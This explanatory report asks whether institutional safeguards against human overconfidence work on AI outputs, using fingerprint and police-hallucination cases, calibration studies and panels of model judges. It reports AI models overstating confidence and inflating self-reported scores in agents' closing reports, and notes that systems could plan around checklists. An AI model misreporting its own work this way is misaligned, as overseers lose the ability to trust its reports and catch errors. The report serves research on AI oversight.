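# Which institutional safeguards against human overconfidence work on AI outputs

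## How do institutions catch confident mistakes, and what changes with a model?

People are overconfident when they are right less often than they expect to be. Experts are prone to this as well as beginners, so institutions that depend on expert judgement have long had safeguards against it. Patients get second opinions, pilots use checklists, courts hear both sides, professions license their members, and investigators study accidents. Many of these institutions now also rely on large language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A model's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones,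 and it is not obvious which of the old safeguards still work on them.

### Two errors that got through

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to that year's Madrid train bombings, and he spent two weeks in custody. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed "sloppy work", according to the summary in JURIST's *FBI Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The FBI had searched a database of some 20 million fingerprints for a match to a print from the Spanish investigation, and the software returned a list of twenty similar prints. It was a senior examiner, Terry Green, who declared the fourth-ranked one "a 100 per cent match", according to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006). Forensic Resources highlights the inspector general's finding that a database of that size can turn up a confusingly similar print from the wrong person.

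As a safeguard, the FBI had two more examiners look at the prints after Green, and neither overturned the result. But both knew what Green had concluded. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), an international panel judged their examinations "tainted" by that knowledge. The panel's recommendations included blind verification, with "previous conclusions unknown to the verifier", as the Inspector General put it. The FBI withdrew the identification only after examining the prints of another man, Daoud, and then formally apologized, according to a later report by the Office of the Inspector General.

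On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police submitted a written report containing an AI model's error to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on the safety of large events. The report supported the force's earlier advice to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa. It gave the club's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported that an interviewee from the force had told him the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was "an AI hallucination". The group had settled on the ban eight days before the report, so the false claim did not cause it, but the group's chair intended to use the report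 to reconsider the whole question.

Several safeguards were in place here too. The force has an intelligence unit, but some of the material bypassed it, and the officer in command of intelligence was not involved in the report. Cooke also thought the force should have challenged its own recommendation harder. The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), after a parliamentary inquiry, that the advisory group then failed to press the police on what they had submitted. The committee also found that the police had not done "even basic due diligence", and it saw evidence that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. Questions in Parliament did not settle the matter quickly either. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first attributed the false match to "social media scraping", then to a Google search, and only later wrote to correct himself. The home secretary declared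 that she had no confidence in him over the affair as a whole, and said this was the first such declaration in two decades (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He has since left the post.

The FBI ran its check, but it added little because the second and third examiners already had the first examiner's answer. In Birmingham, the checks might well have worked, but the false match bypassed them.

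### Overconfidence and calibration

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five answers out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class did better. Overprecision is setting error margins too narrow. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a figure, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

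The three do not move together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores and yet think that they did worse than others; on easy tasks both errors flip. Moore and Healy explain this without any appeal to vanity. Suppose a person expected a score of *m* before a quiz and comes away with a rough impression *y* of how it went. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

estimate = *w* · *m* + (1 − *w*) · *y*

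The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. With *w* at 0.4 and an accurate impression, someone who expected 5 out of 10 would estimate 3.2 after a hard quiz on which they scored 2, which is too high, and 7.4 after an easy quiz on which they scored 9, which is too low. A figure for overconfidence therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and this is probably true for models too.

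Most experiments ask for confidence one question at a time, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure you are, from 50% to 100%. In that set-up, overestimation and overprecision are the same quantity, the one that matters most for checking written work. From here on, overconfidence means stated confidence that is higher, on average, than the share of answers that are right. An author who claims 90% confidence on each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time.

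An author who is right 55% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated but too often wrong to rely on for answers. Readers of that author at least know what to check. An overconfident author, human or model, takes that guidance away, and how much current models do this has to be measured. Overplacement matters less for a model, except when the model has to decide whether to hand a task over to a person who would do it better.

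### Three routes

The safeguards in the table below reduce human error by different routes. The grouping by route is our own and is rough.

| Safeguard | How it works on people | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Someone who did not make the first judgement looks at the same case | Comparison |
| Self-review | The author returns to the work later and rereads it | Comparison |
| Checklist or mechanical check | A fixed list or a calculation exposes what memory and habit skip | Comparison |
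| Adversarial review | An opponent hunts for faults that the author would rather not find | Comparison |
| Exam or licence | A gatekeeper turns away people who have not shown that they can do the work | Admission |
| Reputation and shame | The author expects to lose standing if the error comes out | Consequence |
| Liability | The author, or the author's employer, expects to pay for the damage | Consequence |
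| Incident report and post-mortem | Investigators trace a failure to its cause and change the procedure | Comparison, after the event |

Comparison checks the output against something independent of it. Consequence makes the author expect to suffer for errors, and so take more care or admit doubt. Admission limits who may do the work. Some safeguards belong to more than one category. A licensing board can also revoke licenses, which is a consequence, and a second reader who has to sign the work has their own reputation to protect.

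The routes rest on different assumptions about the author. Comparison assumes almost nothing, because a column of figures that does not add up is wrong whoever wrote it. But the check must be independent, and self-review offers little independence. Consequence works only if the author can foresee a penalty and cares about it. Admission assumes that the person who passed the exam is the person who does the work, and that the exam resembled the work. These differences suggest that comparison should carry over to models most easily and consequence least. This is only an expectation, and the Mayfield case shows that a comparison can fail even when every step is carried out.

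### What counts as transfer

A safeguard transfers to models if it measurably reduces uncaught errors in their output, either through the same mechanism that works on people or through another that can be demonstrated.

Institutions can live with errors that someone stops in time, so the errors to count are the uncaught ones. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) compares two systems that are each right 91% of the time. One flags its errors before anyone acts on them and the other does not, so an institution has far more reason to trust the first. A model that drafts a thousand letters at that accuracy gets ninety wrong, and if a second reader stops sixty of those, thirty go out. Because a check could leave no errors uncaught by flagging everything, the count of uncaught errors has to be reported alongside the amount of sound work the check delays.

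Safeguards on a model should also be judged by their effect on the people around it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the gravest failure may be a gradual loss of the ways people notice, contest and correct errors, rather than any single bad output. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or degrades the institution's capacity to correct itself. If a check on model output catches ten errors but persuades staff to stop looking for twenty others they used to find, it has not transferred usefully from people to models.

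The last part of the definition allows a safeguard to transfer indirectly. The threat of damages may have no effect on a model but still lead a hospital to hire someone to read what the model writes. Liability has transferred if fewer errors then go uncaught.

### Are a model's errors different in kind?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the best-known argument that the old safeguards will not be enough for AI. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts are also safeguards against human error. Schneier and Sanders argue that all of these fit the way people go wrong. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and those mistakes cluster,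 so one calculus mistake makes others likely. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know" when asked about it.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models do not follow this pattern. A model's errors seem to fall at random across all subjects, so it might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus. It is also as confident when it is absurdly wrong as when it is right.

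If that is right, it is a serious practical problem, because human checking is feasible only when the checker knows where to look. An auditor who finds one bad entry goes through the rest of that clerk's entries. A supervisor looks harder at the end of a night shift. When errors are scattered, a spot check can still estimate how many there are, but it no longer helps to find them. In the Birmingham report, for example, the police also wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed around a match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. That looks like a mix-up a careful reader could trace, but the West Ham fixture left no such trail to follow.

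The essay is an argument with examples, though, and it is nearly two years old. Schneier and Sanders also list ways in which models resemble people, such as their sensitivity to how a question is worded. Some recent errors look like ones people make. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics manuscripts it had posted a day earlier, all because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Another fourteen manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal at the frontier of mathematics in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Even if one model's errors are scattered across subjects, they may fall on the same questions as another model's errors, and a second model's usefulness as a checker depends on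 that overlap.

Schneier and Sanders conclude that some old systems for catching mistakes will help with models, but that new ones will also be needed. Making a model double-check its work catches some errors, for example, although models can also produce plausible but invented explanations for their mistakes. Schneier and Sanders also want institutions to use models only for tasks that suit their actual abilities, which is a form of the admission route.

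In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) discuss how to control the most advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. They collect fifty older mechanisms for checking and for saying no, from the referee and the jury to the engineer's stamp and the annual public test of the Royal Mint's coins. From fields such as science, banking, aviation and medicine, they conclude that safety came from putting "a person with something to lose" at a fixed step between the work and its use, such as a peer reviewer who could lose their reputation or a captain who could die in a crash. They argue that an AI has nothing to lose, so it cannot have the final say, and they want a named person responsible for every consequential decision.

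The paper acknowledges that all fifty mechanisms it lists date from a slower world, with risks that people could describe in advance, and that each fails under some conditions. Peer review fails when things move too fast, and bank supervision fails across national borders. Product recalls fail for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can take back once they are public. Checklists fail when a system can read the list and plan around it. The paper presents the fifty mechanisms as illustrations, not as evidence that any of them transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper describes, which is a reason to read its central claim with some care.

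That claim seems too strong even for their own list. Double-entry bookkeeping, which is on the list, exposes an error because two columns disagree, whether or not the clerk fears for the job. The list also includes the examiners of imperial China, who marked copied-out papers so that they could not know whose work they were reading. In the two cases above, the FBI's examiners and the officers in Birmingham had careers and reputations at stake, but that did not prevent the mistakes. They lacked someone who looked at the evidence without already having the answer, or who looked at all. Some safeguards may well need a person with something to lose, but that person will not necessarily catch the error.

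Together, the two works point to five differences between a model and a professional that are likely to determine whether each safeguard succeeds.

- A model has no lasting stake. It has no licence, salary or circle of colleagues to lose. Either something can stand in for these, or the cost has to fall on the developer that built the model or on the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use and relies on its output.
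- It does not tire. The casino's reason for rotating dealers disappears, although Schneier and Sanders note that some models lose track of facts in the middle of long documents, so length may do some of the damage that fatigue does in people.
- It exists in many identical copies. Two doctors trained in different places and have seen different patients. Two sessions of one model share everything except what the user typed, and Rosenbacke and colleagues count one model checking another as a single witness.
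- Its versions change. A surgeon who passed the boards last spring is still the same surgeon, whereas a developer can replace a model within months, and an exam result or a lesson from an accident may not apply to the replacement.
- Repetition is cheap. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. No human expert would put up with that, so here a model may allow a check that institutions could never run on people.

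## How overconfident are current models?

Many safeguards rely on people asking for help when they are unsure, as a junior doctor does by calling a senior one. A deployer can copy this by having the model state its confidence in each answer and having a person review only the answers below some threshold. That works only if the model tends to state lower confidence when it is wrong.

A model's confidence scores can be informative in two ways. They can match its accuracy on average, which is called calibration. They can also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even if every score is too high. A model can have one of these properties without the other, and the second matters more for deciding which answers to review.

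### Two measures

The simplest measure of overconfidence is the confidence gap:

gap = mean stated confidence − share of answers that are right

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, and gets the third and the fifth wrong. Its mean confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

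Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

*p* is the stated probability that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. The five answers above contribute 0.01, 0.01, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.49, which average to 0.248. The wrong answer given with 80% confidence accounts for more than half of the total.

A second model with the same three right answers might state 60% confidence every time. Its gap is zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, hardly better, because it gives the two wrong answers the same confidence as the right ones. A third model that states 90% for the three right answers and 20% for the two wrong ones scores 0.022. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is not a pure measure of calibration, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

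### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading passages and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test. They registered their analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

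That average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists found in people in the 1970s. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on the trivia and reading passages, where they did well. The smallest model was the exception. Michael and colleagues, who include Moore, favour the explanation Moore and Healy gave for people, that confidence is only a rough estimate of one's own performance. They suspect that models also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. The pattern is bad for safeguards because stated confidence is most inflated on the questions where a reviewer is most needed.

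Logic puzzles differ from trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which little besides difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables, by adding up the person's chances of dying at each age within the margin. The margin is included in the question, so the model has information about how hard the question is. With a one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. With a twenty-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

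Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did far better on this test than ordinary chat models. The average stated probability was 53.5% for the five reasoning models, against a real 54.2%, and 66.5% for the six chat models, against a real 52.8%. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3, an old chat model, the stated probability averaged about 80% and hardly changed as the questions got harder.

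The life tables may have been in the models' training data, which would improve their guesses. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The number is small, but a safeguard based on doubt would use exactly these responses.

### Newer models

Some later models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that no model can train on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25², or 0.1875.

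Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.213 despite getting 69% of the questions right. Its confident errors hurt its score more than its right answers helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it is newer than several of the others.

One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5% right, fewer than either of the two best models, but made up for it with better-judged confidence. Another volunteer might have landed almost anywhere in the ranking, so this result is weak evidence about how models compare with people in general.

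Three studies from autumn 2026 tested models from the middle of that year. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran agents three times through 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers by students aged 17, 28 and 45 and asked which student wrote each one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model put a probability on each and then tried to settle them. It settled nine of the 87 that remained after Khaitan and colleagues removed conjectures that someone had already settled or that had no clear true-or-false form.

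| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching exam answers to students (Lee) | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | −27 |
| Matching exam answers to students (Lee) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | +1 |
| Questions on financial documents (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.4 |
| Questions on financial documents (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
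| Unsolved conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

The calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol and its Ultra version ranges from almost perfect to a gap of 51 points, depending on the task. No single figure describes how overconfident a model is, so a deployer cannot apply a figure from a published test to different work.

The largest gap would probably have been smaller with a neutral list of conjectures. The model chose them by its own estimate of success, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimates. Even so, its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. An audit of the marking behind Sánchez's figures found that it had failed some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million", so the true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably below 15.6 points.

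### Confidence after the work

People usually know when they have just struggled with a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same holds for chatbots by asking for score estimates before and after each task. In one experiment, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. The people predicted 13.1 correct guesses, made 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT predicted 13.2, made 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards raised its estimate to 14.4.

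Questions about life at an unnamed university gave a similar result. People predicted they would get 18.0 out of 30 right, got 15.5, and then lowered their estimate to 16.7. ChatGPT predicted 22.7, got 16.3, and then raised its estimate to 22.9. Claude Haiku's estimates, however, became more accurate after the task in both experiments that included it, and Claude Sonnet's did in one of two. People's estimates don't always become more accurate with experience either. After a hard trivia round, people estimated that they had got 9.7 out of 22 right, below the 11 expected from tossing a coin, when they had got 11.5.

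Cash and colleagues think that people draw on the feeling of having struggled, which a model lacks. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon's account of the work, Oppenheimer points out that listeners can tell from a furrowed brow or a slow reply that a speaker is unsure, but a chatbot gives them fewer such cues.

The chatbots in these experiments were free versions from late 2023 to early 2025. *AgentTime* (2026) includes a more recent experiment, in which coding agents estimated their own scores on programming tasks without seeing the hidden tests that determined those scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and often predicted about 80% even on tasks they had failed. The newer Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it estimated 86% on two runs that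 scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 5 was asked for its estimate in a separate turn, but the two older models were asked in the same turn as the work, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. On one very large task, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Supervisors often read an agent's closing report first. On this evidence, the score in that report may be far too high or far too low, and the direction of the error can change between model versions.

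### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A badly calibrated model can still be useful if its stated confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%.

For the unsolved conjectures, the figure was 71%. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician who used the probabilities only to rank the conjectures, and started with the highest, would have spent the time much better than one who chose at random.

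People's confidence is not reliably better than models' at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Cash and colleagues' hard trivia round, people scored 50%, no better than chance, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 65%. On the sketches, people scored 79% and ChatGPT 76%.

In Lee's experiment, which asked six models to match answers to students, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a match was correct. Across about 2,000 matches, confidence correlated positively with being right for only one model, Claude Fable 5, and the correlation was weak (0.12). It was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, so these last three were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy on this task, but its confidence in individual matches did not help identify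 the errors. It was far easier to guess from a confidence figure which model had produced it than whether the match was correct.

However, Lee designed the test to mislead. The 17-year-old had written the most formal of the three answers, and most of the models took formality as a sign of age. A model that relies on a misleading cue will probably be most confident where the cue is strongest, which is also where its answer is wrong. The test used only three texts, all on one topic, and no people took it for comparison. The study therefore shows that current models' confidence can be unrelated to their accuracy, or even higher when they are wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

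GPT-5.6 Sol also showed doubt by declining to match the answers at all in 15 sessions, which the correlations don't capture. It sometimes explained that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous writing sample. GPT-4o, from the same developer two years earlier, never declined.

### Why stated confidence runs high

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues took the confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct answer, and had the model rate its confidence again. They focused on the cases where the rating fell, meaning the model had been more confident in its error than in the truth, and traced which internal components accounted for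 the difference.

A small group of components in the middle and later layers of each network pushed the rating up. When Zhao and colleagues cut the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, the model's bias towards high numbers shrank by 74% to 79%. Largely the same components were responsible across different sets of questions. They responded to the presence of an answer, and much less to whether it was correct. The components that retrieve facts followed a different, longer path through the network.

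This suggests that a model's confidence figure comes from a process partly separate from what the model knows, and that this process produces high figures by default. Damping the components cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model, with smaller gains on a multiple-choice test. Some of that improvement may come from lowering every confidence figure, which corrects the average without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The models are also tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the largest ones work the same way. A deployer that only rents access to a model could not make this change.

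Training may be why models' default confidence is so high. Developers tune models by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer an assured tone, this tuning will teach models to use one. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after such training. Zhao and colleagues suspect the same, but they did not compare models before and after tuning. Developers can also reward honest confidence directly, which is one possible substitute for reputation.

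Deployers can reduce overconfidence with a simple change to the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested prompts that define each band of confidence, with 95 to 100 reserved for absolute certainty. When models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, these prompts improved calibration in every model tested. Older models lost some accuracy, but recent flagship models did not.

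### "Escalate when unsure"

Sánchez's results can be used to try out a rule that a person reviews every answer below 90% confidence. In the harder version of that test, where the folder also held many irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers, 26 of which were marked wrong. Five answers fell below 90%, and four of those were wrong, so the rule would have sent four errors to the reviewer and let 22 through. Claude Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a confidence figure, 23 of which were marked wrong. The rule would have sent 37 answers to the reviewer, including 14 of the errors, and let nine errors through.

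These numbers are small and subject to the same marking problem, but the contrast is large. When GPT-5.6 Sol expressed doubt, it was nearly always right to, but it did so too rarely for the rule to be much of a safeguard. With Claude Fable 5, the same rule on the same questions would have stopped more than half of the errors, but would have required reviewing almost a third of the answers. It therefore makes little sense to use the same threshold for every model. Reviewing the least confident tenth or fifth of each model's answers is more sensible, since it relies only on how the model's confidence ranks them. As Lee warns, this fails when the ranking is wrong. For three of the models in that experiment, a reviewer who checked only the less confident answers would have been checking the wrong ones.

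Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, put 532 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model. When it had to answer, 21.1% of its responses were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, that share fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 43% of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 64% to 32%. A hospital with staff to take over the unanswered questions might accept that, but a public helpline that relies on the model because it has no staff probably could not.

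Asking a model the same question several times can miss overconfidence. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes this as a popular check but points out that it measures how sure the model is of itself, so a model that is consistently wrong will pass. Okutomi's findings fit this. In three open models, questions that GPT-4.1 mini had got confidently wrong were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances than those it had got confidently right.

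A deployer that wants to escalate low-confidence answers therefore has to find out whether, on its own kind of work, the model reports lower confidence in its wrong answers. This requires checking a random sample of the confident answers as well as the doubtful ones, and repeating the check whenever the developer changes the model. Otherwise the escalation rule will appear to work, because nobody checks the confident answers, which contain the errors it misses.

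## Does a second model work as a second opinion?

A person cannot check every confident answer a model gives, but a second model could. It costs little to run, and it can be given a case without the first model's answer, whereas the second and third fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case knew the first examiner's conclusion. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers and to choose training examples. The number of errors a second model catches depends on its accuracy and on whether it makes mistakes on the same cases as the first.

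### Second opinions in medicine

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion from another doctor. Where the studies reported it, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 13% to 15%. Disagreement about treatment can be more common. Among 188 Dutch lung cancer patients, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on the treatment in 37%.

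These figures do not show how often first doctors are wrong, because people who seek a second opinion are a selected group. Many seek one because the first doctor found nothing or the treatment failed. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) followed 173 patients who came to a hospital in Utrecht for a second opinion. The doctors there made a new diagnosis in 23 (13%), which fits the review. But only 26 of the 173 had arrived with a diagnosis, and only two of those left with a different one.

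A second opinion can also change a diagnosis without correcting it. None of the 33 studies had a control group or looked for unintended consequences. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) describes a survey of American prostate cancer patients in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% in the first opinion to 91% in the second, even though some had low-risk disease. It is hard to tell from these figures which opinion was better.

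Second opinions can also be less independent than they look. According to interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, summarised by Jahanzeb, doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting small disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. A model has no relationships like these. Human second opinions find some errors, but nobody has measured well how many, so they are a rough baseline for judging models.

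### Why independence matters

The mathematical case for asking several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that each judge is right more than half of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that the judges make their errors independently. The majority is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

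0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if all nine make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. To find out where, researchers give every judge the same cases, mark each answer as right or wrong, and calculate how strongly the errors of each pair of judges are correlated. An error correlation of 1 means that two judges fail on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. A formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation into an effective number of votes:

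n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving five small open models two different prompts each, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 votes. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1 / *r*. At Kohli's correlation, the limit is 2.6 votes, and five judges already provide almost two.

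Treating correlated votes as independent evidence can lead to false conclusions. Hossain and colleagues used their ten judges to compare sets of answers, a hundred pairs at a time. In up to 28% of these comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair only once did not.

### Panels against the best single model

In Kohli's main experiment, nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences without seeing one another's answers. The labels classified the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

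To see how accurate the panel would have been if its models erred independently, Kohli simulated one in which they did, with each model keeping its own error rates on easier and harder items. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Three further tests gave similar results.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
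|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two hypotheses is more plausible | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model matched or beat the panel on every test. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been marked. On the main set, the models averaged 67.5% accuracy, 4.5 points below the panel. A deployer who doesn't know which model suits the task can therefore reasonably use a vote to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

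When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that if nine equally accurate judges made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made matters slightly worse, raising the error correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. The test deliberately includes sentence pairs on which people disagree, and about a third of the human annotators agreed with the models on the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong. But the models' errors also overlapped heavily on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed with each other. The panel provided 2.67 effective votes on those pairs.

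Kohli estimates that human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pooled answers of the hundred annotators. Colleagues who trained together would probably share more errors than strangers picked this way. The comparison also favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. People may well be more independent than models on this task, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

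The same problem appears in work closer to what institutions do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. As in Kohli's experiment, the vote did much better than the average model (74.6%), and it beat 11 of the 15. Adding more models of the same kind would not have helped with some of the hardest questions, which depended on a document the models did not have or on a ruling made after their training.

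Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting fails to identify them. This seems too generous, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence that the models collectively know the answers.

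### Forty years of shared bugs

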